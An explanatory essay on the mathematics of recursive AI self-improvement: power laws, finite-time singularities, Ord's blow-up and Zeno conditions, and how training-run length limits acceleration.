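# Could AI progress accelerate without limit?

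## What would it mean for AI progress to become arbitrarily fast?

A capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) system can help with AI research, and the next system may then help more. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. If the help grows with every round, progress speeds up. In some mathematical models of the process, AI capability passes every finite level before a specific date. In others, progress continues at a faster but steady pace, or speeds up only temporarily.

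### Good's argument

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

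The explosion comes from repetition, which Good left implicit. People build a first system that designs AI better than they do. That system builds a second, which designs AI better still and builds a third. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this repetition explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He also includes earlier stages in recursive self-improvement, even when humans still do almost all of the research and AI only helps.

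By that loose definition, the process has started. Ord lists minor examples of AI systems finding better training algorithms, devising a more efficient way to multiply matrices, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes the automation of AI research as just beginning.

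Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably", because a better designer may also face a harder design problem once its predecessors have made the easy improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats how much further improvement each improvement produces as the open question. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team brought to a self-sustaining reaction at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in such a pile depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. It grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later.

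Something similar can happen with improvements to AI. Suppose that a gain of 10 units enables a further gain of 5, which enables 2.5, and so on. The gains continue forever, but their total never exceeds 20. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". He contrasts it with an "intelligence combustion", in which returns are just large enough to sustain steady growth like that of the world economy. He also contrasts it with an explosion, in which AI systems quickly turn their gains into better hardware and algorithms for themselves. He uses the pile only as an illustration, and says that uranium is not evidence about minds.

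The pile also shows that a working feedback loop need not accelerate in the sense that matters here. Its neutrons doubled every two minutes from start to end. That pace depended on how long the loop took, and a small fraction of neutrons that came out late lengthened the loop. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same k on their own, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

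### Kinds of growth

To discuss acceleration, we need to distinguish between a level and its growth rate. The level is how capable or efficient AI systems are on some numerical measure. The growth rate is the proportional increase in that level per unit of time. For example, a level that rises from 50 to 55 in a year has grown at 10% per year.

The same progress can be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

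Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its growth rate falls as the level rises. Exponential growth multiplies the level by the same factor each year, so its growth rate stays constant and every doubling takes the same time. Exponential growth can be slow, though people often use the word to mean "very fast". Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computer chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that would multiply it by ten billion, but the growth rate would be the same in the tenth year as in the first.

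In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. A level that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing super-exponentially if the pattern continues.

Hyperbolic growth is a special case, in which the growth rate rises with the level, as a power of it. In the simplest version the two rise in proportion: double the level and the growth rate doubles as well. Compare it with the other kinds by starting three quantities at 1, all growing at first at a rate of 100% a year. (The rate applies continuously, which is why the exponential one ends the year at 2.72 instead of 2.)

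| Time in years | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes half a year to double to level 2. By then its proportional growth rate has also doubled, so the next doubling takes a quarter of a year, the one after that an eighth, and so on. These infinitely many doubling times add up to one year, so the quantity passes every finite level before the year ends. Mathematicians call the end of that year a finite-time singularity.

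After a tenth of a year, all three quantities are still between 1.10 and 1.12, so someone measuring them with an error of a few per cent could not tell them apart.

A model can produce this behaviour without an extreme assumption. It needs increasing returns, meaning that doubling the level more than doubles the amount gained per year. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models he reviewed.

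### Three claims about acceleration

"AI progress will accelerate" can mean at least three things:

1. Growth rates will rise for a while.
2. Growth rates will rise very high, far above anything seen so far.
3. Growth rates will rise without bound, so that progress eventually exceeds any rate one cares to name.

AI progress would become arbitrarily fast only if its growth rate were unbounded, and even that would not guarantee a finite-time singularity. If the level of AI capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, it would grow by 1,000% in the hundredth month, and its growth rate would eventually exceed any number. But the level would still be finite on every date. A singularity requires the growth rate to rise so steeply that the level passes every finite value before some fixed date.

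Ord finds it quite plausible that growth rates will become very high but stay bounded. In this scenario, AI capability starts out growing exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the research is fully automated, the rounds cannot get much shorter, and growth settles into a new and much faster exponential. Later, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. Someone who watched only the middle of this process would see growth rates keep rising, and might well fit a hyperbola to them.

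A measured rise in growth rates directly supports the claim that they rise for a while. How high they can go depends on things a trend line does not show, such as how short a round of research can become. No measurement over a limited period can establish that rates will rise without bound, because that depends on how progress would behave at levels nobody has reached. Ord likewise concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

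Acceleration can matter in practice even if it is bounded. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster once, with no further speed-up, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the old pace. Safety research and public deliberation might not speed up with it, and many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion would be present without one.

### What to make of the infinity

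Modellers who write equations with a singularity typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before the critical date. Most do not expect infinite AI, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field does.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary exponential growth. A few animals in a large territory multiply exponentially at first. Overcrowding affects them from the start, but so slightly that an equation without it fits the early data very well. The effect grows faster than the population, though, and eventually the population levels off. The full curve is S-shaped, and the exponential equation fits it very badly.

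Hyperbolic growth could break down in the same way. Some influence too small to notice at first would have to take over before the singularity, the date on which the model becomes infinite. Physicists often treat singularities in their own models as signs that the theory has stopped applying and that something it leaves out has become important. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a "strong assumption" and expect frictions in any finite natural system to bend the curve into an S shape far short of infinity. They add that nobody knows where those frictions would set in for automated AI research.

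How useful the hyperbola is until then depends on how high the ceiling is. In the example above, the hyperbolic quantity reaches level 2 after six months and the exponential one after a little over eight. If growth stopped at about that level, choosing the wrong model would have put a forecast off by about ten weeks. But the hyperbolic quantity reaches level 100 in just under a year, while the exponential one takes 4.6 years. If the ceiling were far above 100, the hyperbola would be wrong about the end but would still predict most of the growth much better than the exponential. Ord considers a model successful if it predicts a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives do, even if that part lasts only a short time. It may well be short, since the hyperbolic quantity goes from 10 to 100 in 33 days.

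Some measures are an exception to the rule that the infinity cannot arrive, because they can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Engineers rate a system by its mean time between failures, which would be infinite for a system that stopped making mistakes. The same system would score only 100% if it were rated by the share of answers it gets right. Ord uses this case to show that a vertical line on a graph may reflect the choice of measure, and that other systems could still be much more capable.

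### The word "singularity"

"Singularity" has a precise mathematical meaning, but most writers on the future of technology have used the word to mean something else. According to Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of ever faster technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

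The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machines. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses it for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, because that would be "a point where our models must be discarded". His singularity is a limit on prediction and doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. His later conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, make this explicit, describing a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century, while Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

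In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He introduces the mathematical idea with the function 1/x, which passes every finite value as x shrinks towards zero. He says his own singularity is different because the growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", though people with unenhanced minds would perceive a break in history. Kurzweil does believe that growth in information technology is super-exponential, with the exponential growth rate itself growing exponentially, but this double exponential growth remains finite at every date.

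Good's intelligence explosion is another idea, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from a general economic speed-up. His example of such a speed-up is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work and the world economy doubles every few months, even though nothing in the model is smarter than a person.

Genewein and colleagues remark that people now use "Singularity" loosely for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI, including growth that has no mathematical singularity. So someone may, without contradiction, expect Vinge's or Kurzweil's singularity within a few years and think that hyperbolic growth in AI will never start.

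## Which kinds of growth reach infinity in a finite time?

In the hyperbolic example above, doubling the level doubled the growth rate. The feedback in AI research could be weaker or stronger than that, so modellers usually put an adjustable exponent, p, into the equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level of the capability measure, k is a constant, and the left side is the speed at which A rises, in units of A per year. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. If p is 1, the speed doubles and growth is exponential. If p is 2, the speed quadruples, which gives the hyperbola from the earlier table.

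### The power law

The growth rate is the speed divided by the level, or k × A^(p−1). It falls as A rises if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and climbs if p is above 1. Call its starting value g and the starting level A₀. The solutions are:

- For p below 1, A = A₀ × (1 + (1−p)gt)^(1/(1−p)), which rises forever but more slowly than any exponential.
- For p = 1, A = A₀ × e^(gt).
- For p above 1, A = A₀ / (1 − (p−1)gt)^(1/(p−1)).

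The bracket in the last formula shrinks to zero at t = 1/((p−1)g), when A becomes infinite. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the same date in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If growth starts at 100% a year, the numbers are as follows.

| Exponent p | A after t years, starting from 1 | A becomes infinite after | Doublings of A until the growth rate is 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
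| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | never | the rate falls |
| 1 | e^t | never | the rate is constant |
| 1.01 | 1/(1 − t/100)^100 | 100 years | 332 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 10 years | 33 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 1 year | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1/√(1 − 2t) | 6 months | 1.7 |

The last column uses the fact that after N doublings, A is 2^N times its starting level, so the growth rate is g × 2^(N(p−1)). At p = 1.1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by only 7%. A tenfold rise in the rate therefore takes about 33 doublings, during which A multiplies by ten billion. Those 33 doublings take up the first nine of the ten years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all occur in the last year.

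When p is close to 1, whether A ever becomes infinite makes little difference to its growth for a long time. With p at 0.99, 1 and 1.01, A reaches about 14,000, 22,000 and 38,000 after ten years. All three curves have grown more than ten-thousandfold and are still within a factor of three of each other, even though the third will become infinite in another 90 years and the other two never will.

Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time also depends on p for the whole feedback loop, which can differ from the exponent in a single equation. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do all the research. The speed at which ideas accumulate is K × A^φ, where K is the stock of capital, A is the stock of ideas and φ is some positive number. If φ is 0.5 and K never changes, ideas grow only quadratically. But better ideas raise output, and the economy turns part of its output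 into more capital, which then does more research. With this feedback included, the growth rate of A rises at least as fast as A^(φ/2). For φ = 0.5, the overall p is therefore at least 1.25, and the model has a singularity.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the power law, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. Suppose instead that the speed is some arbitrary function of the level:

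dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, gaining a small further amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time the climb takes:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is always positive and the integral is finite, A passes every finite level before time T. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at all times, however fast it grows. Ord calls the convergence of this integral the blow-up condition. Small fluctuations in f don't usually change whether A reaches infinity in finite time, unless they push f to zero or below.

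A singularity requires infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so the doubling times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. In a power law with p = 1.1, the first doubling takes about eight months and each later one takes 6.7% less time than the last. Times that shrink by a fixed percentage have a finite sum, which here is ten years.

If f(A) = A × log A, where log is the natural logarithm, the growth rate is log A. Each doubling of A adds about 69 percentage points to the growth rate, so it rises without bound. But after many doublings, the Nth one takes a time proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite limit, so there is no singularity. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential.

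Double exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, but for any practical purpose it is more explosive than the power law with p = 1.1, which does. If the double exponential starts at 2.72, so that its growth rate also begins at 100% a year, it multiplies by about 10^64 in five years. The power law multiplies by 1,024 in the same time. The power law becomes infinite in year ten, but it overtakes the double exponential only in the last fraction of a second before then, a fraction with more than 900 zeros after the decimal point.

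Some functions reach infinity in a finite time but stay small until just before the end. If f(A) = e^A and A starts from 0, A becomes infinite after exactly one year, yet one second before that it has only reached 17. That curve is not a hyperbola, and neither is the singular growth that results from f(A) = A × (log A)². Genewein and colleagues write that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, which is true of power laws but not of growth in general.

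Ord suggests one way growth could be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from each other's work. Their total contribution is then proportional to A × log A. Kurzweil had earlier favoured this form for a similar reason, and because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. The range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, while a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find would make growth slower than exponential. Ord would regard this range as little more than a curiosity if improvement were continuous, but it becomes much wider if each round of improvement takes time.

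Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. Trammell and Korinek use the same terms in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and also list two less dramatic possibilities, a permanently higher growth rate and a lower one.

Type I growth can come from an ordinary economic model. Aghion and colleagues assume that machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology improves at a steady rate. If depreciation is zero, output grows at the rate of technological progress plus the savings rate times the level of technology. If technology improves by 2% a year from a starting level of 0.1, and the economy saves 20% of its output, then output grows by 4% a year at first, 6% after 35 years, 10% after 70 and 18% after 105.

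### Why rising growth rates are not enough

Rising growth rates are therefore compatible with both types. One example is Ord's earlier series of 10%, 20%, 30% a month and so on. Another is a power law with p = 2, which also starts at 10% a month but becomes infinite after ten months.

| Months elapsed | Ord's series, growth per month | Power law with p = 2, growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
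| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 8 | 90% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 110% | infinite |

For most of the period, Ord's series looks far more alarming. Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month, so A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. In terms of f(A), the growth rate is proportional to the square root of log A, so the feedback is weaker than in the double exponential.

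Dividing 1 by the growth rate distinguishes the two columns. The power law gives 10, 9, 8 and so on, a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity, while Ord's series gives 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero. This is a better test of data than checking whether growth rates have risen, but a straight line towards zero implies a singularity only if it continues.

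Collecting more data cannot remove that reservation, because the blow-up condition concerns all levels up to infinity. Climbing through any finite range takes a finite time as long as f stays positive, so the measured range adds only a finite amount to the integral. Whether the total is finite depends entirely on levels nobody has measured.

Suppose A starts at 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year and follows a power law with p = 0.5 until it reaches one million. This takes about 2,000 years, during which its growth rate falls steadily to 0.1% a year. Researchers could reasonably conclude that returns are diminishing. But if p then changes to 2, without any sudden jump in speed, A becomes infinite 1,000 years later. Conversely, p could be 2 throughout the measured range and drop to 1 just above it, leaving only exponential growth.

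Fitting a power law hides this problem, because it assumes the exponent p is constant. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent has been changing.

Changing the measure can also change the exponent. If A follows a power law with p = 1.1, its square root follows one with p = 1.2, and its tenth root one with p = 2. All three reach infinity on the same date. So does log A, although taking the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity makes its growth no longer exponential, as in the chess example. The choice of scale therefore strongly affects whether growth is super-exponential, but has much less effect on whether there is a singularity, provided the scale has no upper limit.

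### Curves with a ceiling

In a power law, diminishing returns slow growth down but never stop it. Even with p = −1, where doubling A halves the speed, A keeps rising as the square root of time. To get a ceiling, modellers subtract a second term that acts like the overcrowding in the earlier animal example. For a hyperbola with a ceiling at 1,000, the equation could be:

dA/dt = A² − A³/1000

The damping term slows growth by 0.1% at level 1, 1% at level 10 and 10% at level 100. At level 1,000, it cancels the first term and growth stops.

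Starting from level 1, the undamped hyperbola reaches level 100 after 0.99 years and infinity after one year. The damped curve reaches level 100 less than two days after the hyperbola does. It passes 500 about two days after the hyperbola becomes infinite, and 990 two days after that. It then approaches 1,000 without ever reaching it. Its growth rate peaks at level 500, at 250 times the initial rate.

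Anyone who measured A up to level 10 with an error of a few per cent would find a nearly perfect hyperbola and no sign of the ceiling. They could predict when A would complete its next tenfold rise to within two days. But their predictions beyond that would be completely wrong, and the same data would fit a ceiling of ten thousand or ten million just as well.

There can also be a limit on how fast A rises. If the speed dA/dt has a maximum, the curve ends up as a straight line. If the proportional growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, has a maximum, the curve settles into a fast exponential. Either limit rules out a singularity even if A itself has no ceiling.

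### Can anyone test for a singularity?

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) aim to replace speculation with tests on benchmark scores and on data-centre records of power and bandwidth. Much of their mathematics restates the conditions above. If A always grows at least as fast as a power law with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the date in the formula. A doesn't become infinite in a finite time if its speed stays below some function whose blow-up integral is infinite.

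Their main addition is a test for a singularity. They plot the logarithm of the speed against the logarithm of the level over a moving window of time, and take the slope as an estimate of p. If the slope exceeds 1 by more than the statistical error, and limits on power and bandwidth are not holding growth back, they treat this as evidence for a singularity. If the slope does not exceed 1 by that much, and a bound derived from those limits also has an infinite integral, they consider the system certified as safe from a singularity.

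The procedure has a problem when applied to their own capability score, which cannot become infinite however capable AI systems become. They base the score on benchmark losses, which measure a system's errors, and assume that each task has a minimum achievable loss. The score rises as the logarithm of the loss falls towards that minimum. If the losses start at ten times their minimums, the score starts at 0 and can never exceed 2.3. Using the logarithm of the remaining distance to the minimum would remove the cap, but an infinite score would then only mean that a system had made as few errors as those benchmarks allow.

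The slope also depends on where the scale has its zero, which Jafari and colleagues treat as a harmless convention. They set the zero at a reference date. If this is done with the hyperbola that becomes infinite after one year, the slope is below 1 for the first six months, so the test misses the singularity during that time. Adding 1 to an ordinary exponential that starts at 1 makes the slope start at 2 and stay above 1 forever, so the test gives a false positive indefinitely.

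Even with a better scale, the safety certificate would be weak. Half of the test depends on whether the slope exceeds 1, which is hard to show with noisy data, so a system passes more easily when the measurements are worse. The other half, based on physical limits, doesn't make up for this. Jafari and colleagues bound the speed of improvement by the rate at which hardware can process information, times a function of capability that represents how much improvement the processing yields. An electricity meter helps to measure the first factor, but they can estimate the second only over the range already observed. If the second grows faster than in proportion to capability, a fixed power supply does not rule out a singularity.

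One of their formulas for the latest possible date of the singularity is wrong. If p = 2, k = 1 and the power law holds only from level 2 upwards, the formula puts that date half a year in the past for a system now at level 1. The premises don't limit how long the system takes to reach level 2, or guarantee that it ever will.

This leaves a way to estimate p locally, on a scale whose zero has some independent justification. The method is testable, although Jafari and colleagues have not applied it to real data. They give a standard formula for how many measurements it would require. Suppose the measured speeds scatter by about 20% and the levels are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thirtyfold range. About 25 independent measurements would then give an 80% chance of distinguishing p = 1.1 from p = 1 at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing p = 1.01 from p = 1 would take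 about 2,500.

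## Can growth still blow up if every round of improvement takes time?

In the equation dA/dt = f(A), every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI company first has to train a new model, or a chip maker has to design and manufacture a new chip. The generation time is the time from one system to the successor it helps build. In Fermi's pile, the late neutrons lengthened the generation time and slowed the growth. For AI, the generation time also determines whether growth can reach infinity.

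### AI researchers that run on the chips they improve

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed an early model of this loop, which Ord retells in simplified form. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes chips faster, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on the new chips, so they think twice as fast and complete the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so chip speed becomes infinite after four years.

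On this schedule, the tenth doubling takes 34 hours, the twentieth takes two minutes, and the thirtieth takes about a tenth of a second. Each doubling requires someone to invent, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff started with a cost of computing that halved every four years. He assumed that this pace is proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting AI systems as members, so costs halve every two years when there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. A steady budget buys more artificial scientists as prices fall, and the community becomes infinite on a finite date, however small the budget. This takes about 11 years if one year's budget initially buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, about four and a half years if the budget is ten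 times larger, and about 21 years if it is ten times smaller.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing costs would keep falling. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith that more would be discovered.

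In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) explored how weak the feedback could be and still produce a singularity. He assumed that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, there is a singularity. Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that growth is exponential if speed is proportional to total knowledge, but that there is still a singularity if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge. The A × log A equation lies between those two cases and gives a double exponential, which is easy to compute, contrary to Moravec's guess that growth between them would be "non-computably rapid".

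Kurzweil's preference for that equation comes from a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec replaced his earlier equations with the power law, in which any exponent above 1 is enough for growth to blow up.

Moravec's threshold can also be expressed in terms of machine generations. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, and the first takes a year to build its successor, the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The total time grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, with about 12,000 in the first ten years. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the times add up to about 1.64 years, so infinitely many generations fit into that period.

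### Ord's theorem

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this into a general condition. Suppose that A stays constant during each round and rises only at the end of it. Then A has a finite-time singularity if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes split a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
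- The gains add up to infinity, so that A eventually passes every level. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never exceeds its starting level plus that sum, however many rounds there are. But if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, a finite number of rounds takes A past any given level. Those rounds end before the total of all the generation times has elapsed, so A passes every level before then.

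Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord considers a loop whose nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8 and then 2,048. After the fourth round, 25 months in, it has 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the rounds shorten too slowly. In Ord's other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and only adds 1/n to A, yet this loop reaches a singularity after about 100 years.

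As with the double exponential, the process without a singularity is by far the more dramatic of the two.

### Why larger gains cannot replace shorter rounds

With p = 2, the hyperbola starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive only at the end of each year, and each gain is the square of the level at the start of that year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. After six years it exceeds ten trillion but is still finite. A much steeper function than the square would produce larger numbers, but each would still be finite because it would be the sum of two finite numbers.

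Growth in this example isn't heading towards a singularity, but its doubling times look very much as if it were. Averaged over each year, they are 12 months, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2, 1.1 and 0.6. They soon halve with every round, as in the simplified Solomonoff model. Meanwhile, the number of doublings per round rises from one in the first year to almost 22 in the sixth. From the third round on, each round has about twice as many doublings as the last, each taking about half as long, so the round still takes a year. Someone who recorded only one doubling time per round could easily mistake this for growth towards a singularity.

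Ord therefore wants researchers to measure generation times separately. A doubling time depends on both how long each round of improvement takes and how much it achieves, and only shortening the rounds can bring about a singularity.

Any fixed delay keeps A finite, even if AI companies make many small improvements all the time, so that A rises smoothly rather than in steps. Suppose the speed at which A rises today depends on its level one year ago. Throughout the first year, the speed depends only on past levels, which are finite, so A is finite at the end of that year. The same reasoning applies to the second year and every later one. Ord notes that A can reach infinity in such an equation only if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

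But a fixed generation time does not limit the growth rate. In the example with yearly rounds, A doubles in the first year, triples in the second and grows sevenfold in the third, and this factor eventually exceeds any fixed number. Progress becomes arbitrarily fast without a singularity. The growth rate stays bounded only if the proportional gain per round is also limited.

### What a shortest possible round does to the series

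Every round of improvement must take some minimum time, because it involves computation and physical computers need time for each operation. The length of that minimum matters far more than its existence.

Suppose each round still doubles A, as in the series of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, but no round can be shorter than a month. The first five rounds take 3.875 years. The sixth would have taken about three weeks and now takes a month, like every round after it. From then on, growth is exponential. A doubles 12 times a year, 24 times the initial rate, and so grows 4,096-fold annually.

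| Shortest possible round | Years until rounds stop getting shorter | Growth per year after that | A after four years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 2-fold | 8 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 16-fold | 32 |
| 1 month | 3.875 | 4,096-fold | 64 |
| 1 week | 3.97 | about 10^16-fold | 256 |
| 1 day | 3.996 | about 10^110-fold | 2,048 |
| none | 4 | – | infinite |

The acceleration looks much the same in each of the last four rows until shortly before the end of the fourth year, after which the rows differ greatly. With a minimum of three months, A takes another five years to grow a millionfold, while with a minimum of one week it takes less than five months. The growth factor in the last row that has a minimum is so large that some other limit would surely apply first.

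### How long a round takes now

AI research contains improvement loops of very different lengths. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it prompts and tools, can take seconds. Better chip designs for existing factories avoid the wait for a new manufacturing process, though the factories still have to make the chips.

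More exact figures exist mainly for training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimated that training a frontier model took about three months. At the time, frontier models were released roughly one to two years apart. The difference is roughly the time researchers spent finding improvements, including by running experiments, although they also keep working while a model trains.

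Training continues after pretraining, for instance with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on its answers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, described this later phase as far shorter than pretraining, but noted signs that it was becoming longer and more important. Both phases may therefore limit how short a round of improvement can become. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report how long each phase takes.

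### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Eth and Davidson study a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone accelerate progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. They expect long training runs to delay such an explosion rather than prevent it.

Their main reason is that a company can use more efficient training to produce either a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in less time. If a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, the company could cut the run to a third of its length and put the remaining tenfold gain into a larger model. Companies would have good reason to accept shorter runs if progress were very fast, because a model that took months to train would be outdated on release.

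If the company could repeat this split forever, its runs would take 60 days, 20 days, 6.7 days and so on, for a total of 90 days, and training would satisfy the Zeno condition. Eth and Davidson claim more generally that runs could approach zero duration "as long as each training run can be made somewhat faster than the last", but this doesn't follow. Runs of 32, 31, 30.5, 30.25 days and so on keep getting shorter but never drop below 30 days. Even runs that approach zero may shrink too slowly for their total to be finite, as in the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum, and points out that Eth and Davidson do not suggest that the improvements could continue indefinitely.

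Davidson's note estimates how much retraining delays the acceleration. His rough median is that AI software must double in efficiency five times before research on it becomes twice as fast, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or above ten. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time. That takes a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the computation. Each doubling then takes 11% less time than the last, instead of 13%, and the whole acceleration takes about 20% longer. If research became twice as fast after only one doubling, retraining would raise the number needed to two, and the acceleration would take about 70% longer.

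He also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. If research speed doubles after every three doublings of software and new algorithms take effect immediately, capability becomes infinite after about 5 months. If models must be retrained, it takes 16 months when the first run lasts 100 days and 10 months when it lasts 30 days. Retraining causes a longer delay here than in the first calculation, where companies had time to shorten their runs as AI gradually took over more of the work.

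We cannot use the spreadsheet to determine whether retraining rules out a singularity, because it updates the AI continuously rather than in separate rounds with a minimum length. It is more useful for estimating the delay over a finite range, although Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot spread the work of a training run over enough chips at once. A run consists of many successive updates to the model, each building on the last, and extra chips help only with the work within an update.

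His median numbers also suggest that training runs would shorten more slowly than capability grows. If halving the run takes six doublings of software efficiency, cutting it from 100 days to one day takes about 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain. Software might reach its limits well before training runs reached a minimum of one day.

### Loops that run in seconds

Ord's argument still rules out a singularity for an AI agent that rewrites its own scaffold, provided there is a minimum generation time. That would be little comfort if the agent improved quickly. For example, if each rewrite took ten seconds and made the agent 0.1% better, it would complete 8,640 rewrites a day and improve about 5,600-fold daily.

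When loops are this short, the outcome depends on whether the gains continue. Ord thinks they would soon run out, because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes a system good at AI research and the model inside it stays the same. This is plausible, but it is a judgement, and he cites no experiment. Early attempts at self-improvement did fail. Solomonoff reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko succeeded in several fields but had not found good heuristics for itself. Both programs were very unlike current AI systems, so their failure is weak evidence about agents built on language models.

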